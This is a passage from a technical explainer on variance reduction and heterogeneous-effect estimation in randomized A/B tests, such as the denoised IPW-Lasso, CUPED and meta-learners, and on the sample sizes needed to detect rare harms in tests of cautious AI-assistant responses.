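B(X) predicts the user's outcome from their traits. The term α₁·W subtracts the same constant from everyone's outcome, as centring does, and α₂·B(X)·W subtracts an amount that depends on the user. The regression fits α₁ and α₂ to minimise the remaining error.

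The added terms do not change the CATE that the regression estimates. Among users with the same traits, B(X) is a fixed number and W averages zero, so B(X)·W also averages zero. It is therefore uncorrelated with any function of the traits and cannot absorb any of the effect that the linear model should explain. This holds for any B, however inaccurate its predictions. If the predictions are uninformative, α₂ goes to zero as the sample grows and the adjustment reduces to centring.

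The analyst first divides the users into parts, as in cross-validation (Guan and colleagues use five in their simulations). A machine-learning model, such as a random forest, predicts the outcomes in each part after training on the other parts, which is called cross-fitting. The analyst can then finish with either of two algorithms. Algorithm 1 fits the whole equation at once, with the Lasso penalty on the trait coefficients but not on α₁ or α₂. Algorithm 2 first regresses Y·W on W and B(X)·W by ordinary least squares, then fits the Lasso to the residuals, which serve as a cleaned outcome.

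In large samples the two algorithms give the same answer, but the second has two practical advantages. An analyst who doubts that the effect is linear can use the cleaned outcome in any other regression method. The R² of the first regression, which is the share of variation in Y·W that W and B(X)·W account for, also roughly measures how much noise the cleaning removed.

For the eight users in the earlier example, Algorithm 2 with no B(X) regresses Y·W on W, which gives α₁ = 0.5, the share of users with a bad ending. Subtracting 0.5·W from Y·W changes the weighted outcomes from +2, 0 or −2 to +1 or −1. The means are still −0.5 for heavy users and +0.5 for light ones, but the sum of squares falls from 16 to 8, so R² is 0.5. Without user 4, the weighted mean for heavy users was 0 instead of −0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each Y brings it to −0.33, and subtracting 0.75, the value of B* for heavy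 users, brings it back to −0.5.

Cross-fitting prevents the predictions from absorbing the effect by predicting each user's outcome with a model trained only on other users. Without it, a flexible model can memorize the outcomes it was trained on. If its prediction for each user equals that user's outcome, Y·W − B(X)·W is zero for every user, and so is every estimated effect. Partial memorization shrinks the estimated effects toward zero. *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) warns of the same bias in estimates of average effects. With cross-fitting, a user's prediction cannot depend on which arm the user was in, so it is unrelated to W.

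### The best prediction and the augmented outcome

Guan and colleagues prove that the B(X) that removes the most noise is B* = (1 − p)μ1 + pμ0, which weights each arm's mean by the probability of being in the other arm. *Improving Precision of RCT-Based CATE Estimation using Data Borrowing with Double Calibration* (2023) arrives at the same quantity and calls it the counterfactual mean outcome, since it is the expected outcome in whichever arm the user did not get. The control mean μ0 has weight p because a share p of users are treated and so miss the control outcome.

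The same formula is best for estimating average effects. Najmi and Keselman (2026), in *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, explain the backward weights with the example of a very small treatment arm, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few treated users. The adjustment should therefore focus on predicting those users' outcomes, even if it predicts the control arm's outcomes less well. They also show that the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the variance of its error. For weighted outcomes, subtracting B(X)·W instead of B*·W adds (B − B*)²/(p(1 − p)) to the variance.

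With B* in place, the cleaned outcome is

Y·W − B*·W = μ1 − μ0 + T(Y − μ1)/p − (1 − T)(Y − μ0)/(1 − p)

Statisticians call the right-hand side the augmented IPW, or doubly robust, outcome. It takes the predicted effect, μ1 − μ0, and corrects it using the weighted prediction error for the arm the user was in. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate converges to the truth if either the outcome predictions or the allocation probabilities are right. In a randomized test the probabilities are right by design, so the estimator of the average effect is guaranteed to be consistent, as Sechidis and colleagues point out. Poor outcome predictions make it less precise but don't bias it.

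In the earlier example, 3% of users with a long-term illness had bad endings under treatment and 2% under control, so B* is 0.025 in an even split. A treated user with a bad ending gets a cleaned outcome of +1.95 instead of +2, and a treated user without one gets −0.05 instead of 0. For control users, the signs reverse. The mean is still 0.01, and the noise barely changes because each value moves by only 0.05.

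In practice, Guan and colleagues often recommend predicting the outcome from the traits with both arms pooled instead of estimating B*, because μ1 and μ0 are difficult to estimate separately when one arm is small. The pooled prediction differs from B* by (1 − 2p) times the CATE, which is zero in an even split and small when the effect is small. If 1% of users get the treatment, the harm rate is 0.15% and the effect is 0.05 percentage points, using the pooled prediction adds about 0.00002 to a variance of about 0.15.

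### What the theorem promises

Guan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 bounds the error of the denoised Lasso. If the penalty is large enough, then with high probability the mean squared gap between estimated and true effects is at most four times the product of the penalty and the total size of the true coefficients. The required penalty depends on the standard deviation of the regression noise. Less noise permits a smaller penalty, which lowers the bound.

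Removing all the removable noise would lower the limit by a factor of √17 (about 4.1) for the uncentred well-being scores, but by less than 0.1% for a harm that affects 0.15% of users when all users have the same risk.

Denoising reduces the error bound by a constant factor, which doesn't grow with more data. With or without denoising, a company needs four times as many users to halve the theorem's bound. If most coefficients are zero and the traits are not too strongly correlated, a better bound applies. It is proportional to the variance of the noise instead of the standard deviation, and doubling the number of users halves it, again with or without denoising.

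The theorem's conditions are mild. The traits must have bounded values, and the predictions must converge to some function as the sample grows, though the function can be wrong and the convergence can be slow. A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular test. The theorem also assumes that a formula sets the penalty, but Guan and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, which their proof doesn't cover. They support this choice with simulations, in which cross-validation picked smaller and more stable penalties after denoising.

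Tian and colleagues had already added a step to make their modified regression more precise. Guan and colleagues object that this step reduces the variance of the ordinary least squares estimator specifically, and that nobody has shown that it is valid for the Lasso. They instead clean the outcome column before the analyst chooses an estimator.

### CUPED and regression adjustment

Companies have been removing similar noise from average effects for more than a decade. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED and tried it at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If the treated users were more active than the control users in the month before the test, the mitigation cannot have caused that gap, so CUPED subtracts a multiple of it from the difference measured during the test.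 At Bing this cut the variance by about 50%, about as much as doubling the number of users would.

*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) presents CUPED as adding a term with mean zero to an existing estimate, which is also the principle behind W and B(X)·W. With the best multiple of that term, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the term and the estimate, so a correlation of 0.7 removes 49% of the variance.

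Regression adjustment does much the same by regressing the outcome on the arm and on a measure from before the test. The simpler version fits one slope for both arms, and the fuller version fits a slope for each. Deng, Hagar and colleagues explain that, in large samples, both are special cases of CUPED that weight the arms differently. The single slope weights each arm's slope by that arm's share of users, but the best weighting uses the other arm's share. The two versions agree when users are split evenly. But suppose 1% of users get the treatment, and past activity predicts current activity with a slope of 1 in the control arm and 0 in the treatment arm. The single slope is then 0.99, while the best one is 0.01. Adjusting with the single slope adds noise to the small treatment arm, where most of the uncertainty already is.

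This does happen, though rarely. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, about 0.1% of experiments had standard errors more than three times as large with a single pooled coefficient as with no adjustment. The paper lists Statsig, the platform OpenAI bought, among those that commonly use a single pooled coefficient. The denoised Lasso avoids this problem because regressing Y·W on W and B(X)·W is equivalent to regressing Y on a constant and B(X) with each user weighted by W². The total weights of the two arms are then in the ratio (1 − p) to p, which is the backward weighting.

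Guo and colleagues extended regression adjustment to machine-learning predictions at Facebook. They include cross-fitted predictions as a column in the regression instead of subtracting them from the outcome, so that in large samples bad predictions cannot make the estimate less precise than a plain difference in means. In A/A tests, where both arms get the same version, on 48 commonly monitored outcomes, the method's variance was over 70% lower than without adjustment and about 19% lower than when adjusting only for the outcome's value before the test.

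### When denoising helps with rare harms

A developer should not expect savings of 50% or 70% for a rare harm. Activity is easy to predict from past activity, but few users have a history of bad endings. For a yes-or-no outcome and a small effect, the possible gain follows from the variance formula. Let b be a user's baseline risk. The mean square of Y·W among users with that risk is about b/(p(1 − p)), and the removable part is about b²/(p(1 − p)). Averaging both over all users and dividing gives the R² of the first regression in Algorithm 2, provided the predictions are accurate:

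R² ≈ E[b²] / E[b]

The ratio is the average baseline risk of the users who go on to have the bad outcome, since users with a higher risk appear among them more often. If everyone has a risk of 0.15%, R² is 0.0015 and denoising does nothing useful. Denoising helps if the harm is concentrated in users the company could have identified beforehand as high-risk.

In the next table, the overall rate is still 0.15%. Five-sixths of the bad outcomes occur in a high-risk group of varying size, and the rest are spread evenly over everyone else. The last column shows how much the number of users would have to increase to reduce noise as much as perfect denoising would.

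| High-risk group | Risk in that group | R² | Equivalent increase in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat risk) | n/a | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 2.5% of users | 5% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.5% of users | 25% | 0.21 | 26% |
| 0.25% of users | 50% | 0.42 | 71% |

The risk model in the second row identifies a group of 2.5% of users who account for five-sixths of all bad outcomes. That is excellent by most standards, but it removes only 4% of the variance, because the reduction depends on absolute risk and 95% of the people in that group will be fine. Within any group of users with the same risk, denoising removes a share of the variance equal to that risk. For users with a long-term illness, whose rate of bad outcomes is 2 to 3%, it removes about 2.5% of the variance.

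Guan and colleagues report an R² of 0.414 for the Michigan voting experiment and 0.341 for a set of online advertising tests that measured whether people visited a website. Both outcomes are yes-or-no, so the method can clearly remove a lot of noise from binary data. But R² can be high because of centring alone, even if the traits predict the outcome poorly. An 80% thumbs-up rate gives an R² of 0.8 from centring, and recording the same ratings as thumbs-down lowers it to 0.2. To measure what the predictions contribute, an analyst can run the regression with W alone, then add B(X)·W and see how much R² rises.

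A developer could improve the predictions with data from outside the test. A test with a harm rate of 0.15% and 100,000 users contains only about 150 bad outcomes, while the developer's logs may contain many thousands. Guo and colleagues note that a company can train the prediction model once on all its users and reuse it across experiments. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (2026) also uses observational data to estimate the counterfactual mean outcome more accurately. Subtracting any function of pre-assignment traits from the outcome leaves the CATE unchanged, so a model trained on unrepresentative users would remove less noise but wouldn't bias the estimated effect.

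Language models could also supply the predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) proposes using them to predict outcomes in experiments, and notes that they can process text treatments, such as differently worded messages, without anyone coding the wording by hand. A company testing cautious answers could give a model a user's earlier conversations and the new instructions, and have it estimate the chance of a bad outcome. For the rare harm above, this would help only if the model could identify people whose risk is in the tens of percent.

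The remaining variance comes from the outcomes themselves, so reducing it means changing what the analyst counts. In 25 tests of search rankings at Airbnb, Deng, Hagar and colleagues separated out the bookings that both rankings would have produced about equally. These bookings contained most of the noise and little of the effect. Counting only the other bookings raised the number of statistically significant results from 4 to 8, but it could introduce a small bias if the ranking affected the discarded bookings.

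A similar step works in the distress example. The two versions of the assistant behave identically until the system first detects signs of distress, so the mitigation cannot affect users for whom that never happens. The company could run the detector silently in the control arm and count only bad endings that follow a first detection, which leaves the effect unchanged. If a third of bad endings occur without a detection, leaving them out lowers the variance of the weighted outcome by about a third, because the variance of a rare outcome is nearly proportional to its rate. This works only if the moment of first detection doesn't depend on the arm, so the company couldn't use a distress label that appears after the assistant has changed its tone.

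## How the method compares with other estimators

A company that has tested the cautious answers could analyze the same data with many other estimators. They differ mainly in what they predict before estimating the effect and whether they assume the effect has a particular shape.

### What the rivals do with a randomized test

Ordinary regression with interactions predicts the outcome from the traits, the arm, and each trait multiplied by the arm. The coefficient on "long-term illness × treatment" is the extra effect on users with a long-term illness. Tran and colleagues consider this impractical when there are many traits. The S-learner (S for "single") is a similar machine-learning method. It trains one model with the arm as an extra input, predicts each user's outcome under both arms, and takes the difference.

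The T-learner ("T" for "two") trains a separate model on each arm and subtracts their predictions. Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2018) explain its weakness in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. The two models' errors cancel when they go in the same direction but add up when they go in opposite directions, and training the models separately does nothing to make the errors cancel.

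The X-learner starts with the same two models and uses each to predict the outcome that users in the other arm would have had in its own arm. A treated user's imputed effect is their actual outcome minus the control model's prediction, and a control user's is the treatment model's prediction minus their actual outcome. The method then fits a model to the imputed effects in each arm and averages the predictions of these two new models. It was designed for tests with one small arm.

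The R-learner predicts outcomes with both arms pooled and subtracts the predictions from the observed outcomes. It then fits the effect function that, multiplied by T − p, best matches the residuals. With an even split, this amounts to regressing (Y − prediction)·W on the traits, which is the denoised method with α₁ fixed at 0 and α₂ at 1.

The DR-learner regresses the augmented, or doubly robust, outcome on the traits, so it needs a separate outcome prediction for each arm.

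A causal forest grows many decision trees, each of which splits users where the effect seems to differ most. To estimate the effect on one user, it compares treated and control users who often end up in the same branches as that user. This avoids assuming a shape for the effect, but it doesn't produce a short table of coefficients.

Kato and Imaizumi's CATE Lasso penalizes differences between the two arms' coefficients. It needs neither p nor a separate outcome prediction, but it assumes that outcomes are linear in the traits within each arm. Guan and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons.

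### A simulation that suits the denoised Lasso

Guan and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 users and 50 traits in which, by their estimate, the treatment effect accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in outcomes. They measured each method's error as the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true effects on 10,000 new users, averaged over 500 runs. The last row of the table is a benchmark, calculated from their formulas, that shows the error from using the true average effect as the estimate for every user.

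| Method | Error, p = 0.5 | Error, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised IPW-Lasso | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| R-learner | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| DR-learner | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| Causal forest | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| X-learner | 1.53 | 4.10 |
| T-learner | 2.58 | 3.51 |
| Plain IPW-Lasso | 2.76 | 3.07 |
| True average for everyone | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The benchmark equals the standard deviation of the true effects. Plain IPW-Lasso does worse than this benchmark at both allocations, so an analyst who knew the average effect would have done better to assume it for every user than to use IPW-Lasso's estimates of who responds.

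Much of plain IPW-Lasso's error comes from the uncentred outcome. The simulation's formulas imply outcomes with a mean of about 24 and a standard deviation of about 15. In an even split, the weighted outcome has a noise variance of about 4 × (24² + 15²) ≈ 3,200, and the mean contributes about 70% of it. With 1,000 users, the estimated average effect alone has a standard error of about 1.8. A model that kept no traits would have an error of roughly √(2.06² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.7, which is about what plain IPW-Lasso achieved. The same calculation for p = 0.2 gives 3.1.

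If the analyst first centred the outcomes by subtracting 24 from each, the error of a model without traits would fall from 2.7 to about 2.3. The lack of centring directly accounts for about 30% of the squared error. It also increases the error indirectly, because the added noise makes the most important trait harder to detect. That trait has a true coefficient of 2, and centring would cut the standard error of its unpenalized estimate from about 1.8 to 1.0.

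The gap between 2.76 and 0.84 therefore overstates what the new method adds, since any careful analyst would centre the outcome. The R-learner is a fairer comparison, and the denoised Lasso's error is 18% lower than the R-learner's in the even split and 15% lower at p = 0.2. In the even split, the two methods differ mainly in whether the regression fits α₁ and α₂ or fixes them in advance. Fitting them probably helps because a random forest trained on a few hundred users tends to make predictions that are too close to the mean, and multiplying those predictions by a number above 1 can spread them out.

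The design also favors the denoised Lasso because the true effect is exactly linear and a single trait produces 94% of its variation. Guan and colleagues used the Lasso for the final step of the R-, DR- and X-learners, but they acknowledge that the setting is somewhat unfair to the causal forest and the T-learner, which cannot easily be made linear. When they made the baseline outcome vary less, the gaps narrowed but their method stayed ahead. The X-learner ranks last at p = 0.2, which is odd for a method meant for arms of unequal size, and they do not explain it.

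The outcomes are also unusually predictable. They depend only on the recorded traits and a random error with a variance of 1, so perfect denoising could remove 99.9% of the noise. If the outcome were a rare harm with about the same risk for every user, even perfect denoising could remove almost none of the noise. In a test that splits users evenly, the R-learner, the DR-learner and both versions of the IPW-Lasso would then regress nearly the same values on the same traits, so the choice among them would hardly matter.

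### Uplift curves and two field experiments

With real data, nobody knows the true effects, so Guan and colleagues used uplift curves. The analyst fits a model on some users and uses it to rank the others by predicted effect, highest first. For each k, the curve shows the difference between the arms' mean outcomes among the top k users, multiplied by k. This estimates how many extra outcomes would result from treating only those k users. A larger area under the curve means a better ranking. For the cautious answers, with bad endings as the outcome, the top-ranked users would be those with the greatest predicted harm from the mitigation.

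An uplift curve tests only how well a model ranks users by estimated effect. Yu and Sun (2024) note in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* that a closely related score doesn't change if the analyst adds 1 to every estimated effect. A model could therefore rank users perfectly and still predict a benefit for a group that the mitigation harms. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) has a similar limitation. Models fitted to observational data ranked groups of users in the same order as models fitted to an experiment, but the data offered no useful test of whether the models estimated the size of the differences correctly.

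The first field dataset is the Michigan voting experiment, with 229,444 people. Guan and colleagues fitted the models on three quarters of them and drew the curves for the rest. If letters could go to only half of the held-out people, choosing recipients with the denoised Lasso would produce an estimated 2,742 extra voters, compared with 2,333 if recipients were chosen at random. The estimated effect is about 9.6 percentage points in the chosen half and 6.7 in the other half. The gain of 409 voters has a standard error of roughly 155, calculated from the turnout rates and the number of people in each arm, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

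Most of the denoising in this dataset came from centring the outcome. About 38% of people who got the letter voted, against 30% of those who didn't, and p was 0.166. If everyone in an arm had the same chance of voting, B* would be 0.834 × 0.38 + 0.166 × 0.30, or 0.367. The removable variance would be 0.367² / (0.166 × 0.834), or 0.97, out of a total of 0.38/0.166 + 0.30/0.834, or 2.65. Those two turnout rates alone give an R² of 0.37. The reported R² is 0.414, so predicting votes from age, sex, household size and voting history added only about 0.04. Once the outcome is centred, those predictions reduce variance about as much as adding 8% more people would.

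In the fitted effect model, the coefficient on age is 0.0025, or a quarter of a point. This cannot plausibly be the effect of one extra year, because the model would then predict 3.95 + 18 × 0.25, or 8.45 points, for an 18-year-old woman who had never voted. That is above the overall average of 8.1, and almost everyone else would be higher still. The researchers probably standardized age, so that the effect changes by a quarter of a point per standard deviation. Their check on the held-out people supports the finding that the effect increases with age, since it rose steadily across four age bands.

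The other dataset comes from Criteo's online advertising tests. Guan and colleagues sampled 100,000 rows, 85% of them from the treatment arm, and used website visits as the outcome. The denoised Lasso kept 2 of the 12 traits. Among the 25,000 held-out users, showing the advertisement to the half it ranked highest would produce an estimated 236 extra visits, compared with 130 for a random half and 260 for everyone. Because the traits are anonymized, the results can't show what kind of user responds.

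Here the predictions removed more of the noise. The R² was 0.341, and centring alone would give only about 0.05 if 5% of users visited the site. The targeting result is less certain than it looks, though, because only about 3,750 of the held-out users were in the control arm. At the same 5% visit rate, the gain of 106 visits has a standard error of about 48, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 10 and 200.

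In both datasets, the linear methods ranked people better than methods that assumed no shape for the effect. The DR-learner with a Lasso was among the best in the voting data and nearly tied with the denoised Lasso in the advertising data. These results support using a linear effect model and some outcome adjustment more than they support the denoised Lasso's particular adjustment.

### What independent comparisons add

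Two of the four researchers who developed the denoised Lasso work at the internet company CyberAgent. A method's inventors naturally choose settings where it does well. None of the independent comparisons below includes the denoised Lasso, but several include its close relatives.

Knaus and colleagues compared eleven estimators by adding invented effects to real records of unemployed people in Switzerland. The outcome was the number of months in work, out of 33. The table shows the mean squared error in their simulated experiments with 1,000 people and an even random split. Its last row again comes from the standard deviation of the true effects.

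| Method | No effects | Moderate effects | Large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW-Lasso | 3.8 | 6.7 | 41.7 |
| R-learner with Lasso | 1.6 | 4.5 | 34.1 |
| DR-learner with random forests | 1.9 | 4.3 | 32.0 |
| Causal forest | 2.9 | 5.2 | 29.8 |
| T-learner with random forests | 3.3 | 5.5 | 26.7 |
| True average for everyone | 0 | 3.2 | 41 |

Plain IPW-Lasso does badly in every column because it leaves the outcome uncentred. The outcome, months in work, averaged about 16 with a standard deviation of 13, so not centring it multiplies the noise variance by about 2.6. Where there were no effects to find, plain IPW-Lasso's squared error was 2.5 times that of the R-learner.

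The ranking of the other methods depends on the size of the effects. The R-learner was the best of the four and the T-learner the worst when there were no effects, but the order reversed when effects were large. The large effects were strongly non-linear, and their standard deviation was half that of the outcome. Knaus and colleagues consider this the least realistic of their settings, and the T-learner lost its lead when they added random variation to the effects. The Lasso could also fit non-linear effects, because its 1,749 columns included interactions and powers of the traits. With moderate effects, every method in the table did worse than the true average. Even with 4,000 people, the best methods only about matched it.

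Knaus and colleagues compared estimators in 24 settings, including some without random assignment, and found four that performed consistently well across them: the R-learner, the DR-learner with random forests, a causal forest applied to centred data, and Tian and colleagues' weighted regression with its extra precision step. All four predict outcomes before estimating effects. The Lasso versions were more likely to produce extreme estimates.

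A more recent simulation, in *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026), also found that the best method depends on the true shape of the effect. It covered experiments that randomize whole groups of people. Methods based on Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small trees, were usually the most accurate and generally beat the causal forest. A simpler additive model had similarly low bias when the true relationship was additive, but performed worse when it was not.

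Yu and Sun compared models using data from 12 large randomized datasets, including Criteo's, rather than invented effects. They drew 43,200 small training samples and fitted 16 models to each sample. They then scored the models on held-out experimental data, using the average of (estimate² − 2 × estimate × weighted outcome) with a noise correction. This score differs only by a constant from the squared error in predicting the weighted outcome, which cross-validation also uses to choose the Lasso penalty. In 62% of cases, the fitted model was less accurate than assuming no effect on anyone. In the samples where assuming the same effect for everyone was more accurate than assuming no effect, 80% of the estimates were less accurate than that single effect.

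An S-learner with boosted trees performed best most often, in 25.5% of samples, and did worse than an estimate of zero effect for every user in 6.3%. This is probably because the model can ignore the treatment arm when the arm does little to predict the outcome, which keeps the estimated effects near zero. The causal forest performed best in 0.5% of samples and did worse than the zero estimate in 76%.

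These failure rates would probably be lower in a company's own A/B test. Yu and Sun's training samples had 1,000 to 8,000 rows and deliberately biased assignment, so models that needed the allocation probability had to estimate it. A company knows this probability and may have a thousand times as many users. More data changed the ranking even within Yu and Sun's range. On the Criteo data, a linear R-learner's share of wins rose from 7% with 1,000 rows to 26% with 8,000. A company can still easily check its model before acting on a list of harmed groups, by setting some users aside and testing whether the model predicts their weighted outcomes better than a constant does.

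Some newer estimators are neural networks trained in advance to estimate effects in datasets they haven't seen. *Do-PFN* (2025) reports that such a network was significantly more accurate than common meta-learners (the family that includes the S-, T- and X-learners) in six case studies. Its estimates had relatively high bias and low variance, a combination that often improves accuracy when data are noisy. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares several of these networks with conventional estimators and with its own method, which had the best average rank. Conventional estimators were sometimes the most accurate, but their results varied a lot between datasets. The comparison treats IPW as a method for average effects only, so it doesn't test regressing weighted outcomes on traits.

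### When a flexible model is worth using

Flexible methods do best when the effects are large compared with the noise, they involve curves or interactions that the analyst hasn't included as columns, and there is enough data to detect those patterns. A test of whether cautious answers shorten conversations might meet these conditions, since every user contributes an informative outcome. A test that counts rare bad endings probably would not, because its effects are tiny compared with the noise, and a causal forest would use much of its flexibility to fit chance differences.

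When effects are hard to estimate, a good prediction of the outcome can help. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied an experiment with more than 53,000 students, in which colleges in New York sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from 37%. Estimates from a causal forest were noisy, but using them to choose which students to target still worked better than choosing at random.

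A much simpler model did substantially better. It used a random forest to predict each student's chance b of filing without a reminder, then assumed that the reminder shifted the log-odds of filing, log(b / (1 − b)), by the same amount for everyone. Under this assumption, the effect in percentage points is largest for students with middling chances. Athey and colleagues estimate that using their preferred policy to choose half of the students for reminders would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding all of them. Targeting the students least likely to file did very poorly, although they might seem to need the reminder most.

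If the mitigation lowers the log-odds of a rare harm by a constant amount, it prevents nearly the same fraction of bad endings at every level of risk. The effect in percentage points is roughly proportional to baseline risk, so the company needs to estimate only one number beyond the risk. An analyst using the denoised Lasso could get much of this advantage by adding predicted risk as another trait, as long as the predictions came from a model trained on other users.

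Athey and colleagues warn that their simple model may fail if effects vary in ways that baseline risk doesn't capture. The cautious answers are such a case, since they harm users with a long-term illness and help the rest. The simple model could never show this because it applies a single shift in log-odds, which has the same sign for everybody, but a linear effect model with a column for long-term illness could.

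## How small a safety effect a deployment experiment can detect

Weighting adds almost no noise to the estimated effect on a rare harm, but rare harms are hard to study with any estimator. Suppose a harm affects 0.15% of users and a mitigation cuts that rate by a tenth. A company needs about a million users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Finding out which users benefit can take many more users.

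### How common the relevant conversations are

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
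| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users belong in more than one row. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in measurement greatly affect counts of something so rare. For the same reason, it uses offline tests as well as live traffic.

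None of these numbers measures how many users were harmed, because some users who write about suicide may get good help and others may come to harm without mentioning it. The 0.15% only gives a rough sense of how rare a serious outcome might be.

Later publications have not replaced these estimates. OpenAI gave no new prevalence figures in its February 2026 update on mental health. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These rates are per conversation, not per user, and they mostly measure potential for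 harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterward.

### The number of users a test needs

Suppose each arm has n users, the harm affects a share b of them under control and a share c under treatment, and the analyst compares the two rates. The standard error of the difference is the square root of [b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] / n. By the usual 5% criterion, the analyst reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of tests, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

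n = 7.85 × [b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] / (b − c)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. If b is 0.15% and the mitigation cuts it by a tenth, c is 0.135% and n is about 993,000. The next table applies the formula to other rates and effects.

| Rate without the mitigation | Users per arm, cut by a tenth | Cut by a fifth | Cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 2,130,000 | 504,000 | 67,000 |
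| 0.15% | 993,000 | 235,000 | 31,000 |
| 1% | 148,000 | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 13,500 | 3,200 | 430 |

For rare harms, the effect a test can detect depends on the number of bad outcomes it records. Detecting a 10% reduction requires about 1,500 bad outcomes in the control arm, whether they come from many users or a high rate of harm. Detecting a 50% reduction requires about 47. The most severe harms are therefore too rare for a test to detect a mitigation's effect on them. If a harm affects one user in a million, detecting a 10% reduction would require about 1.5 billion users per arm, more than ChatGPT has, and even a 50% reduction would require 47 million.

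At a weekly rate of 0.15%, a very large company can detect much smaller effects than those in the table. OpenAI could put nine million people, about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, in each arm and detect a relative cut of about 3.4%. A company with five million users would have to enroll 40% of them to detect a cut of a tenth. A longer test also helps if it catches new cases. If different users were affected every week, the rate over four weeks would approach 0.6%, and detecting a cut of a tenth would take about 247,000 users per arm.

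The choice of outcome can undo these gains. Suppose one in ten users who show signs of suicidal planning gets an undesired response from the assistant. Those who get one make up 0.015% of all users, so detecting a 10% cut in that rate would take about ten million users per arm. Detecting a 65% cut, OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in self-harm responses, would take only about 170,000. This may explain why the company's live tests can confirm a large improvement in a model's behavior but still have wide error bars on smaller changes.

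The calculations so far assume an even split. For a given total number of users, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of users who get the new version. This is 4 in an even split and about 101 when the share is 1%, so a test with a 1% share needs about 25 times as many users, or 50 million instead of two million. Only 500,000 of them would get the new version, half as many as in the even split. The extra control users cost the company little if it already records the outcome for everyone, but a great deal if it has to pay for grading each conversation.

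### Differences between groups need more data

The company may also want to know whether the mitigation helps some users more than others. This means estimating an interaction, which is the difference between the effects in two groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains a rule of thumb for this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a test has N users split evenly between two groups, each group is split evenly between the two arms, and the outcome has standard deviation σ. The average effect is a difference between two means of N/2 users each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction involves four means of N/4 users each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

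Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. The interaction's ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter of the average effect's, and matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many users. For the harm that affects 0.15% of users, the mitigation would cut the risk by 12.5% in one half of users and 7.5% in the other. Detecting this difference would take about 16 million users per arm.

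With the original million per arm, the chance of detecting the difference between the halves is only 10%, and estimates that reach statistical significance exaggerate it. In Gelman's simulation, such estimates averaged more than three times the true value. Here the true difference is 0.0075 percentage points, but the significant estimates would average about 0.026 points, which is larger than the mitigation's overall average effect.

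The factor of 16 depends on how the effect is assumed to differ between the two groups. If the interaction is as large as the average effect, the factor is 4, and if one half of users gets all the benefit and the other half none, it is 1. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts the possible patterns into 12 types, partly by whether the effect weakens, disappears or reverses in the second group. Reversals are the easiest to find, and they are also what a company most needs to know about. In the earlier table of 100,000 users, the cautious answers helped one half by a point and harmed the other by a point. The difference of two points is about ten standard errors, so a company that compared those two groups would be very unlikely to miss it.

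Effects on small groups are harder to detect. Suppose the mitigation doubles the risk, from 0.15% to 0.3%, for 1% of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The company needs about 15,700 members of this group in each arm, so it must enroll 1.57 million unselected users per arm. If the group's risk rises only by half, the company must enroll 5.2 million per arm. Detecting the doubling from the overall rate would take far more users, about 105 million per arm, because that rate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.1515%. These figures assume that the analyst chose the group in advance and tests no others.

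### What a zero in the Lasso can hide

The Lasso has to consider many traits at once, so its penalty must be high enough to keep out those that seem relevant by chance. If k traits are standardized and uncorrelated, a common choice is

λ = σ × √(2 ln k / n)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the weighted outcome and n counts users in both arms. For a harm that affects 0.15% of users in an evenly split test, σ is about 0.077. With two million users and 50 traits, λ is about 0.00015. An irrelevant trait's coefficient has a standard error of 0.000055 before the penalty, so this choice sets the bar at 2.8 standard errors. If all 50 traits were irrelevant, the Lasso would drop every one of them in about three tests out of four.

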